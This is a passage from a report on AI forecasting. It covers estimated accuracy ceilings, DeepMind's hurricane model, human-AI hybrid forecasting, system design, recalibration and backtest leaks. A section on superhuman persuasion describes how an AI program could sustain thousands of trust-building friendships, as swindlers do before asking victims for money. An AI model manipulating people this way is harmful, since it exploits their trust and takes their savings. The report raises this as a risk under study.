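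One can get close to 56 by assuming that AI would beat the Pros by 0.04 Brier points, which was the football markets' whole lead over a constant guess of 50%. By Alexander's figures, the Pros' remaining error is about 0.12, so AI would remove a third of it. But most of the markets' lead came from information about which team was at home and which had been winning, which the simple model also used.

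Alexander bases the middle ceiling, 65, on Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters. Its published record suggests a score of about 50, 15 points above the Pros, and he adds another 15 to get 65. He calls the page with that record something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. That would reduce the team's lead to 5 points and, by the same reasoning, the ceiling to 45.

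The highest ceiling, 85, comes from an analogy with chess. After computers first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap still put people ahead. Alexander estimates the computers' advantage is now 2.4 pawns and rounds it up to three because they may still be improving. He thinks three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats Samotsvety as the champion and the Pros as the grandmasters, and the gap between them is 15 points, so three times the gap is 45. Adding 45 to the Pros' score gives a ceiling of 80, and adding it to Samotsvety's gives 95, so 85 is within the range. Using the reviewer's figure of 40 for Samotsvety lowers the range to between 50 and 55.

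Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess suits computers unusually well, because a program can practise against itself millions of times. He answers that he is using chess only to estimate how far top human players are from perfect play, not how easily a machine could reach it. That answer is fair, but a larger problem is that chess has no luck or hidden information, so a grandmaster's shortfall from perfect play is entirely a lack of skill. We can't use that shortfall to work out how much of a forecaster's error is luck, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics disagree about.

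Alexander then translates the scores into probabilities. Suppose a prediction market run by people somewhere between the Pros and Samotsvety in skill gives an event a 50% chance, and the event later happens. AI systems at the three ceilings would have given it, on average, a 54%, 56% or 62% chance.

He admits that this may sound disappointing, but the averages don't show how strongly such a system would disagree with the market. Suppose that half of all the events the market prices at 50% happen. A well-calibrated AI system might rate half of these events at 64% and the other half at 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% will come from the group it rated higher, so its average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. The table gives similar pairs for all three ceilings, along with the expected Brier score, which is 0.25 for the market.

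| Comparison | Ceiling | Average forecast when the event happens | Forecasts that would produce it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% and 64% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety against the Pros | 65 | 56% | 33% and 67% | 0.22 |
| Computers against people at chess | 85 | 62% | 25% and 75% | 0.19 |

The difference between a 36% and a 64% chance of a new tariff would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to build a factory. Alexander also thinks a forecaster this good would be better at noticing which questions to ask. For example, it might ask how likely a pandemic was before anyone else had thought to open a prediction market on the question.

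The numbers aren't very consistent, though. A system that scored 85 would be more than three-quarters of the way from the Pros' score to a perfect one, yet on these markets it would remove only about a quarter of the error. Markets at 50% are harder than most questions, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

Alexander gives 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best people, a separate judgment that doesn't follow from the three comparisons. He had earlier estimated that AI gains about 0.9 points a month on this scale. At that rate, the best systems would go from 30 to about 52 in two years, well above the Pros, and reach 85 in about five. If the reviewer is right about Samotsvety, progress would stop somewhere between 45 and 55, which would still put AI clearly ahead of the Pros.

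### When AI overtook the hurricane forecasters

Weather forecasting is one case in which AI has overtaken trained people. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of each storm's path and strength every six hours. Its specialists compare several computer models and then use their own judgment. Until recently, the best of those models solved the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Google DeepMind's model instead learns patterns from thousands of past storms and from records of the atmosphere (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

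Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the center, reviewed the 2026 season up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). He reported that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

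The center's own figures for the previous year show a smaller and less consistent lead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the model and the official forecasts on the same storms at the same times. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the storm's predicted and actual positions for each.

| 2025 season | DeepMind's model | Official forecast |
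|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days ahead | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Atlantic, 5 days ahead | 173.1 | 168.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead | 87.3 | 111.9 |

The model's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 22% smaller at five days in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast was 3% better at five days in the Atlantic, but that difference means little because there were only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

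Pacific storms probably account for much of the 2026 result. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) describes record activity in the Pacific and a quiet Atlantic. The Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after Lowry's figures end. The model also did well on Isaias. According to KJZZ, it predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted a track towards Louisiana.

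The center's specialists have been able to consult AI models since June 2025, so this isn't a comparison between AI and unaided people. They could have copied DeepMind's forecast and, on average, come closer to the storm's real path. One reason they don't is that officials have to plan evacuations from the center's forecasts. Lowry explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts from jumping around every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error but swung erratically before settling on the right trend. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had found the right path sooner. Part of the 30% gap may therefore reflect the choice to keep forecasts steady rather than a lack of skill, but nobody has measured how much.

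Even so, the result suggests that a plateau in accuracy need not be a limit. Cangialosi and colleagues show that the center's errors in the eastern Pacific fell by roughly half or more from the 1990s and early 2000s, then flattened out. In 2024, one could reasonably have concluded that the remaining error was due to chaos. A year later, DeepMind's model beat the center there by 14% at three days and 22% at five. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are generally about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it compares to a decade of normal progress.

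The model achieved this largely with information that people already had. In KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Franklin attributes its success to subtle patterns in the historical record that a person could not extract unaided. This is an example of the information argument, since a forecaster that could make better use of the same records had a lower floor on its error.

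### Why politics may not be like the weather

The hurricane model had very good data to learn from. Satellites and aircraft measure the atmosphere constantly, and every forecast is scored precisely within five days. In 2025 the center issued 538 forecasts for the two oceans, each covering eight lead times. By contrast, the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, and the early ones are almost no help in predicting the next.

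The laws of physics also stay the same from one storm to the next, whereas a political pattern may stop holding without warning when parties split, voting rules change or new leaders behave unlike old ones. The center's Dan Brown points out, in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), that physics-based models built the baseline from which the AI models learned. Nobody has equations that could provide a similar baseline for predicting what a coalition government will do.

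Unlike storms, people can hide their intentions and react to forecasts. A government planning an invasion will try to conceal its plans. If a widely trusted AI system gave the invasion a 90% chance, the target country might believe the forecast and mobilise. If that deterred the invasion, the forecast would look wrong.

These differences make it harder to learn from past political events, but they don't prove that people have already learned everything there is to learn. Politics leaves an enormous written record of speeches, local news, budgets and court filings, and no person can read more than a small fraction of it. The hurricane result suggests that AI will do best where that record is dense and regular, as in forecasting inflation or legislative votes, and less well on events such as sudden coups. Similarly, Alexander thinks bots may already be very slightly ahead of the best people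 in finance, and very slightly behind them in everything else.

### The argument for superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. He gave no date or reasons. That order is surprising, since one might expect persuasion to be among the last things a machine would learn.

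AI Futures Project applies its reasoning about forecasting to persuasion too. It argues that someone who had only known their native village could not have imagined a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs, so we shouldn't assume that the most persuasive people we have seen are the most persuasive possible. As with the history of forecasting, we can infer from this that the limit could be higher, but not how much higher. A better case starts from specific advantages machines have over people.

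One reason to expect AI to become much more persuasive than trained people is its breadth of knowledge. People resist the same argument for different reasons. One voter may oppose a carbon tax because of a long drive to work, another because of what happened when a neighbouring country tried it. A champion debater will have good answers to the common objections but will have to improvise on the rest. A language model that has learned from a large part of what people have written can answer nearly all of these objections with specific facts. It can also answer within seconds, so it can spend nearly all of a 15-minute written conversation making its case, whereas a person spends much of that time typing and remembering.

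Human persuaders also have limited patience, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list as a minor limitation. A canvasser who has heard the same complaint forty times that day may cut the conversation short, whereas a program will keep answering it courteously. Limited patience probably matters little in a short exchange about tax policy, but it could matter a great deal in talking someone out of a belief they have held for twenty years.

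In the long run, AI's most important advantage could be practice. The fundraisers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI Futures Project estimates that ChatGPT has a few hundred million a day, and asks how efficiently it would need to learn to get something useful from them. Developers could also train a model directly on persuasion by having it talk to many people, measuring how much each person's opinion changed, and making the more successful replies more likely. They could measure the change as soon as each conversation ended, whereas they might have to wait months to learn whether a forecast was right.

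There are good reasons to doubt each step. Training of this kind improves whatever the developers measure, and a change in questionnaire answers is much easier to measure than a change in how someone lives. Tailoring arguments to the listener helps only if people respond to different things, but Coppock and colleagues found that different groups of voters responded to political advertisements in much the same way. Listeners can also adapt, as they did when they learned to ignore junk mail, and they may learn to distrust a stranger who argues fluently and cites a fact for every point.

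Researchers are now running experiments on superhuman persuasion. In *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, written for a talk at Cambridge in March 2026, Hackenburg (2026) described a research programme with more than 100,000 participants. Its latest experiments set AI against increasingly elite human persuaders. He wrote that the findings raise questions about "what happens when machines can change minds better than we can".

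Most of these advantages help with changing opinions. Knowing more facts doesn't obviously help to talk someone into giving up their savings, but patience might. Swindlers who take large sums often spend weeks winning a victim's trust before they mention money, which limits how many victims each can work on. A program could keep up thousands of such friendships at once and abandon any that weren't working without wasting a swindler's time.

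## The case for trained people working with AI

A third view is that the most accurate forecasts will come from trained people who use AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company has a financial interest in this view because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. According to its *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it uses AI for everything from drafting questions to writing reports, but always keeps people involved in work for clients. Hatch adds that the company is building its own AI forecasting tools.

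People who are less accurate than AI overall can still improve its forecasts, because they may know something the AI missed. AI could therefore beat trained teams working alone, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and still lose to the same teams working with AI.

### What people might add

People may be better than AI at deciding what to ask. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes trial runs in which AI wrote questions that depended on data that doesn't exist, left it unclear what would count as a "yes", or missed the political context that would make an answer useful. Forecasting contests don't test this skill, because they give everyone the same questions. Good Judgment gives no failure rates, so it is hard to say how large the human advantage is or whether newer models have removed it.

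People may also notice when a trusted source is wrong. Good Judgment's main example is a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%.

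The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% would have incurred a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, and nobody should have been completely certain. Good Judgment also claims that an AI that relies on market prices can't avoid following the market when it overreacts to news. That is a fair criticism of this system, but developers could withhold the prices.

Good Judgment argues that clients want reasons as well as a number. This is a weaker argument for involving humans, because AI systems also explain their forecasts. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

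The last proposed advantage is teamwork. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, appoints critics to challenge the group's view and lets everyone revise their forecasts. It complains that the superforecasters on ForecastBench didn't work in teams and that an average of only about eight answered each question. Teams are more accurate partly because their members make different mistakes, and an AI system could make mistakes that differ from those of the human members.

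### When averaging helps

Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%. An AI system forecasts 70% and a person forecasts 45%, so the person is further off. But their average is 57.5%, which is closer to the true probability than either forecast. If the person had forecast 75%, the average would have been 72.5%, which is worse than the AI's forecast alone.

The AI's error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to its Brier score, on top of the irreducible error. The error in the average of the two forecasts adds 0.0006 when they are wrong in opposite directions and 0.0156 when they are wrong in the same direction. If each happens half the time, the average adds 0.0081 and is more accurate than the AI alone. If they are wrong in the same direction three-quarters of the time, it adds 0.0119 and is less accurate.

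More generally, let *A* and *B* be the typical errors of the AI and the person, and *r* the correlation between those errors, which runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always alike). Then

cost of the average = (*A*² + *B*² + 2*rAB*)/4.

If the AI's typical error is 0.1 and the person's is 0.15, averaging their forecasts beats the AI alone only if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is below 0.25. If the person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the AI's, averaging helps only if the two tend to err in opposite directions.

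Giving the person less weight makes it easier to benefit from their forecast. With the best possible weights, the person in this example helps whenever *r* is below about 0.67, but the gain may be tiny. If *r* is 0.5, the person should get a weight of one-seventh, which lowers the average squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0096. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, says that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the others already know. But being different isn't enough. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a mix of 80% market price and 20% AI forecast did slightly worse than the market price alone.

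Choosing the right weights requires knowing how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) proved that a person who doesn't know this can still find a rule guaranteed to improve their own forecasts if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors aren't positively correlated with theirs. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person.

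They then compared GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and found a correlation of 0.963 between human and AI errors. When they added the AI's forecasts to recalibrated human ones, the error stayed at 0.154. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian cut the correlation to about 0.5, but the error fell only to 0.153.

That correlation probably makes human and AI judgment look more alike than they are. If an event with a 50% chance happens, everyone who gave it roughly even odds is wrong by about 0.5 in the same direction. Two forecasters who misjudge such events by 0.1 in unrelated ways would still have errors correlated at about 0.96 when measured against the outcomes. The original human forecasts also had an error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would give, so these data are poor evidence about trained forecasters.

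### An experiment from 2023

The best-known experiment on AI-assisted forecasting is now mainly of historical interest. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, asked 991 people recruited online to predict six numbers, such as a stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Every participant could consult a chatbot.

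One group used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group used the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group used an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the deliberately biased one. The biased assistant's own predictions were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

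One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, accounts for much of this odd result. Many people seem to have confused that figure with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant's higher numbers happened to bring them closer to the truth. Without that question, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

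The cause of the gains is hard to identify because the control group's assistant was both weaker and forbidden to forecast. The gains could have come from a better model, from seeing a number to start from, or from discussing the question in terms of probabilities. The biased assistant's success suggests that good advice doesn't fully explain them. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much AI helped compared with no AI. It also didn't test whether people with AI beat AI alone.

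Crowds benefited less clearly than individuals. The median forecast of the group with the good assistant was not reliably better than the control group's. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant made the median much worse, probably because it pushed many people in the same direction and their errors no longer cancelled out.

Schoenegger and colleagues warned that the benefit of human involvement might be temporary. They wrote that people working with a chess computer could still make a difference from about 1994 to 2004, after which the computers were too strong for people to add anything.

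### People, AI and both

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared all three on 30 live questions from Polymarket. The participants were students and other adults from Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three but made individual forecasts. Only some could consult a language model, and Ming later sorted them by how they had used it.

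| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with AI did better than the best model alone, which scored 0.046 (lower is better). But all 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without it and far worse than AI alone. Those who used AI to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

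Ming presents this as a pilot study. People chose how to use the AI, and the nine successful ones were also more curious and humbler about their own knowledge, so they might have done well anyway. Ming writes that these nine matched or beat the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found no benefit from combining people with AI. The researchers asked 346 managers, three investors with business degrees and a range of language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They scored how well each resulting ranking matched the actual ranking by money raised, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The best person scored 0.45, the best model 0.74, and their combined ranking 0.67. The person's errors would have had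 to differ a great deal from the model's to make up for such a large gap in accuracy.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a voting rule and found a similar result. A person and a machine each answer yes or no independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the rule should be right about 80% of the time. On each of six existing datasets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the machine alone, because people and machines tended to make the same mistakes.

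Other research is more favourable to mixed groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups of people and language models did better than groups of either alone. The people were more varied, although the models were individually more accurate. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate after the models were given the median human forecast, which probably contained information the models lacked.

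Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters working with AI do best remains untested. None of the experiments with individual people gave superforecasters a current AI system and compared them with that system working alone. A superforecaster would probably be a much better partner for AI than an online volunteer.

### When people make an AI forecast worse

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company has a person review forecasts from an AI that is already much more accurate than the person. The reviewer will correct some errors but introduce more. The researchers think people would then contribute more by choosing the question and gathering information before the AI makes its forecast, and by deciding what to do afterwards.

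A capable reviewer can also make a forecast worse by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a person reads a news report and raises their forecast from 50% to 60%, then sees that the AI's forecast is also 60% and goes up to 70%. If the AI's forecast was based on the same report, the second increase was a mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its model, people and AI with largely different information do best together at first, but as the AI improves, it eventually does better alone because people keep misusing its advice.

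Adjusting the forecast makes more sense when the person has information that the AI lacks, such as from a private conversation with a negotiator. Hatch expects people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing. This is plausible, but uncertainty alone doesn't favour people. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail field experiment in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast period was short. However, shops have much more data to work with than a diplomat trying to predict a coup.

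Help doesn't necessarily make people as persuasive as AI either. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters still lost to AI after coaching.

### Cost and speed

A small difference in accuracy may matter less than the difference in price. Scott Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten a forecast about a project to end the common cold and other respiratory infections. It cost $8 and took five minutes. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of these infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Another company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Nobody will know who was right until 2040, and agreement among three forecasters on one question is little evidence of accuracy.

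Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 each, $20,000 would buy 2,500 AI forecasts. Most people with a passing interest in a charity would never hire the team, so their realistic alternative to the AI's forecast is their own guess. AI can also update a forecast every morning, which would be expensive with a team of people.

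Many decisions don't need the extra accuracy. A company that plans to build a factory unless the chance of a new tariff exceeds 30% will build it whether the forecast is 10% or 14%. Accuracy matters more when the forecast is close to the threshold and a mistake would be very expensive.

This suggests using AI for most questions and paying people to study the few that are important or on which forecasts differ. Berger and colleagues' rule saves labour similarly by adding a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person vote.

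A forecast is useless if its question is badly written, so Good Judgment's point about choosing questions becomes more important as forecasts get cheaper. But AI may also help people choose and write questions. FutureSearch's system flagged to Alexander that the United States doesn't routinely track colds across the whole population, so it might be impossible to tell whether the rate of colds had halved.

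Accountability is another reason to involve people, even if they leave the AI's forecast unchanged. In Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting*, the security expert Juliette Kayyem argues that AI predictions should inform important decisions but that a person must remain responsible for them.

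## How AI forecasting systems work and what makes them more accurate

An AI forecasting system consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that runs searches, repeats the forecast and adjusts the result. Strong systems tend to follow similar steps. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built one at the investment firm Bridgewater and describe it in unusual detail in *AIA Forecaster*.

### One question from start to finish

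In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked AI systems, as if it were 1 July 2026, whether the first official estimate would show that the UK economy grew by more than 0.6% in the second quarter. The quarter was already over, but the Office for National Statistics would not publish its estimate until 13 August.

The system first reads the resolution rules, which define what counts as a "yes". Here, only the first estimate counts, not later revisions, and growth of exactly 0.6% means "no". Bots can lose many points at this stage. Metaculus describes some that mistook open questions for settled ones and gave near-certain answers, and one that lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

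Next, the system splits the question into parts. For example, FutureSearch's system for prediction markets gives each question to six research agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools. They cover the current situation, how often similar things have happened, the key factors, expert opinion, the case for "yes" and the case for "no". Three more model runs each make a forecast from this research, and the system takes the median. The whole process costs about $0.60 per question.

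The research works best when the model chooses each search after reading the results of the last one. For example, it might find strong growth in April and then search for a one-off cause. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) allows up to ten such rounds. For questions drawn from data series, it also gives the model a base rate, which in this case would be the share of past quarters in which growth exceeded 0.6%. For one data source, it skips the language model and forecasts from the most similar past cases.

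The system then repeats the whole process, because two runs of the same model can find different articles and reach different answers. AIA Forecaster uses ten runs. Suppose five runs on a question about UK growth gave 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 45%, which average 30%. The average Brier score of several forecasts always equals the Brier score of their average plus their variance. The variance here is 0.007, so the 30% forecast will score 0.007 better than the average of the five runs' scores, whatever the economy did.

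In AIA Forecaster, another copy of the model acts as a supervisor, which reads the explanations from all ten runs, looks for disagreements and runs new searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average only if it is highly confident in the change. Alur and colleagues found that simply asking a model to read the ten forecasts and produce a final one was worse than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

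### Recalibration

The last step corrects forecasts that are too close to 50%. According to Alur and colleagues, a language model may give only a 60% chance to an event whose real chance is about 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this.

The usual correction is Platt scaling, which works with the logarithm of the odds. For a probability *p*, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The corrected probability *p*′ comes from

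logit(*p*′) = *a* · logit(*p*) + *b*.

If *a* is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. The other number, *b*, moves every forecast in the same direction, either towards "yes" or towards "no", which helps if a system predicts "yes" too often. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, an 80% forecast (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 4^1.5 = 8 to 1). The 30% forecast for UK growth would fall to 22%, and a 50% forecast would not change.

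The correction helps only if the system's forecasts were too close to 50%. It improves the expected Brier score by about 0.008 on events the system puts at 80% if they happen 89% of the time, but worsens the score by the same amount if they happen 80% of the time.

Recalibration made AI forecasts more accurate in 2025. Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts from the first half of that year and lowered their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Alur and colleagues used it to lower their score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They set *a* to the square root of 3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid tailoring it to their test. When they instead fitted the correction to an older set of questions, the score fell only to 0.1104.

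That gain may be disappearing. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that Platt scaling made a system using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, 1.7% less accurate. Newer models may hedge less, so the correction makes their forecasts too extreme. The particular correction used in the study may also not have suited the new questions.

### What each part is worth

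In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first on ForecastBench. Its rank alone doesn't show whether Cassi had a better model, better searches or a better way of combining forecasts. Researchers find out which parts of a system make it more accurate by changing one at a time. The table shows what Alur and colleagues found when they did this with AIA Forecaster.

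| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better base model (GPT-4o to o3) | 0.149 | 0.124 | 16% |
| Search in which the model chooses its queries | 0.123 | 0.114 | 7% |
| Recalibration | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6% |
| Averaging ten runs instead of using one | 0.118 | 0.114 | 4% |
| Supervisor instead of a plain average | 0.114 | 0.113 | 1% |

The first row comes from a harder set of questions than the other rows. The gains overlap, so they can't be added up. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 in the same scaffold, much worse than the older o3.

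Metaculus's contests also suggest that the base model matters most, at least when competitors use models of different quality. In the first four quarters, bots that gave a leading model one simple prompt finished in the top five. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a leading model, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolds then made a much larger difference.

The five best bots with scaffolds beat similar models with a simple prompt by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Leading base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was equivalent to between six months and a year of progress. Metaculus summarized the gain as about nine months. These estimates are probably slightly too high, because the top five bots in any tournament tend to have benefited from luck as well as skill.

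Search can matter far more than the table suggests. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days. It scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than if it had answered 50% every time. The base model's knowledge was over a year out of date, and recent news probably decided many of these questions.

More thorough research also seems to help. Wang and colleagues found that search made all eight models they tested more accurate, and that the improvement was closely correlated with how many pages a model read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but with search it read less than one page per question and improved less than average.

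Averaging more runs soon adds little accuracy. If the runs vary independently, averaging *n* of them removes 1 − 1/*n* of the error due to that variation, which is 80% with five runs and 90% with ten. Averaging ten runs lowered AIA Forecaster's score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, so by this formula unlimited runs would lower it only to about 0.1135. Combining different models should help more, but in *ForecastGym* the average of four models from four developers was no better than the best of the four.

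Much of the advice that bot makers give each other has weak support. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of prize-winning bots, those that calculated base rates explicitly, or capped how extreme their forecasts could be, tended to rank higher than other winners. When Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026, neither practice was clearly linked to accuracy. Averaging several forecasts and pushing forecasts towards the extremes were each associated with slightly lower scores. None of the 33 features examined had a statistically significant link with accuracy after correction for the number of tests. However, the survey covered only 42 bots, so it could easily have missed a useful technique.

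### Training on questions that have resolved

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast. The model makes many forecasts on questions with known outcomes, software scores the forecasts, and training makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to good scores.

Metaculus reviewed several attempts to train models for forecasting. Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod, scored 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions that its developers had kept out of its training. A model about seven times its size, without forecasting training, scored 0.211. Training also brought OpenForecaster, a small model from Max Planck researchers, closer to older commercial models. Neither matched the best models of its time.

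The forecasting company Mantic, working with the AI company Thinking Machines, did better by starting with a larger model. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, and raised the model's score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where giving every outcome the same probability scores zero. This matched Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. Mantic also found that the best combination of four models included the trained one, partly because its errors differed from the others'.

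The largest improvements have come in models that forecast poorly to begin with. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one's research, which cut its error from 0.924 to 0.749 on the version of the Brier score that counts every outcome. Giving every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771, so training took the model from worse than uninformed guessing to slightly better.

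Training may help strong systems more if it is used to correct their finished forecasts. Systems often give incompatible answers to related questions. For example, a system might think a candidate is more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one, even though every win by five points is also a win by at least one. To correct such mistakes, Yuan and colleagues had one model write related questions, ran their GPT-5.1 system on all of them, and trained a small model to read the system's reasoning and adjust its answers.

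With access to the reasoning, the trained model cut the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs. Without that access, the model cut the score by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from using the evidence in the explanations rather than from making the numbers agree.

Training a forecasting model on past events can teach it to recall outcomes rather than predict them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns who won an election, then uses that fact to answer a practice question about the primaries. Training on questions in date order prevents this, but it mainly teaches the model to forecast events soon after the last ones it learned about.

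### Why backtests mislead

Many of the figures above come from backtests, because live tests are slow. FutureSearch, which uses backtests to develop its products, defends them as controlled experiments that let it immediately compare two versions of a system on the same questions. It also reports that backtests rank systems in much the same order as live tests. Backtests are a reasonable way to choose between versions of one system, since both versions face similar leaks of information about the answers. They are much less reliable for comparing AI with people, because the people made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

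Search is the most obvious source of leaks. Alur and colleagues asked a search tool for information about a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page. A subtler leak occurs when today's search engine selects old pages based on what later turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

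A model may have learned an event's outcome even if its training data officially ended before the event, because some later information can get into the data. Telling the model to ignore information from after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when a fact became known, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system given the date during a 2025 test can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner. They found similar flaws in at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another. A system can also find an old human forecast online and copy it.

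Correlated questions can make test results misleading even if no answers leak. Suppose that one election determines the answers to 100 questions, and each of two parties has a 50% chance of winning. A system that answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A system that is certain one party will win scores either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, but it has a 50% chance of a perfect score. If researchers test many systems, the one with the best score may well be an overconfident system that got lucky. The usual confidence intervals will not reveal this, because they treat the 100 questions as independent even though the answers all depend on the same election.

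### Two early claims of parity

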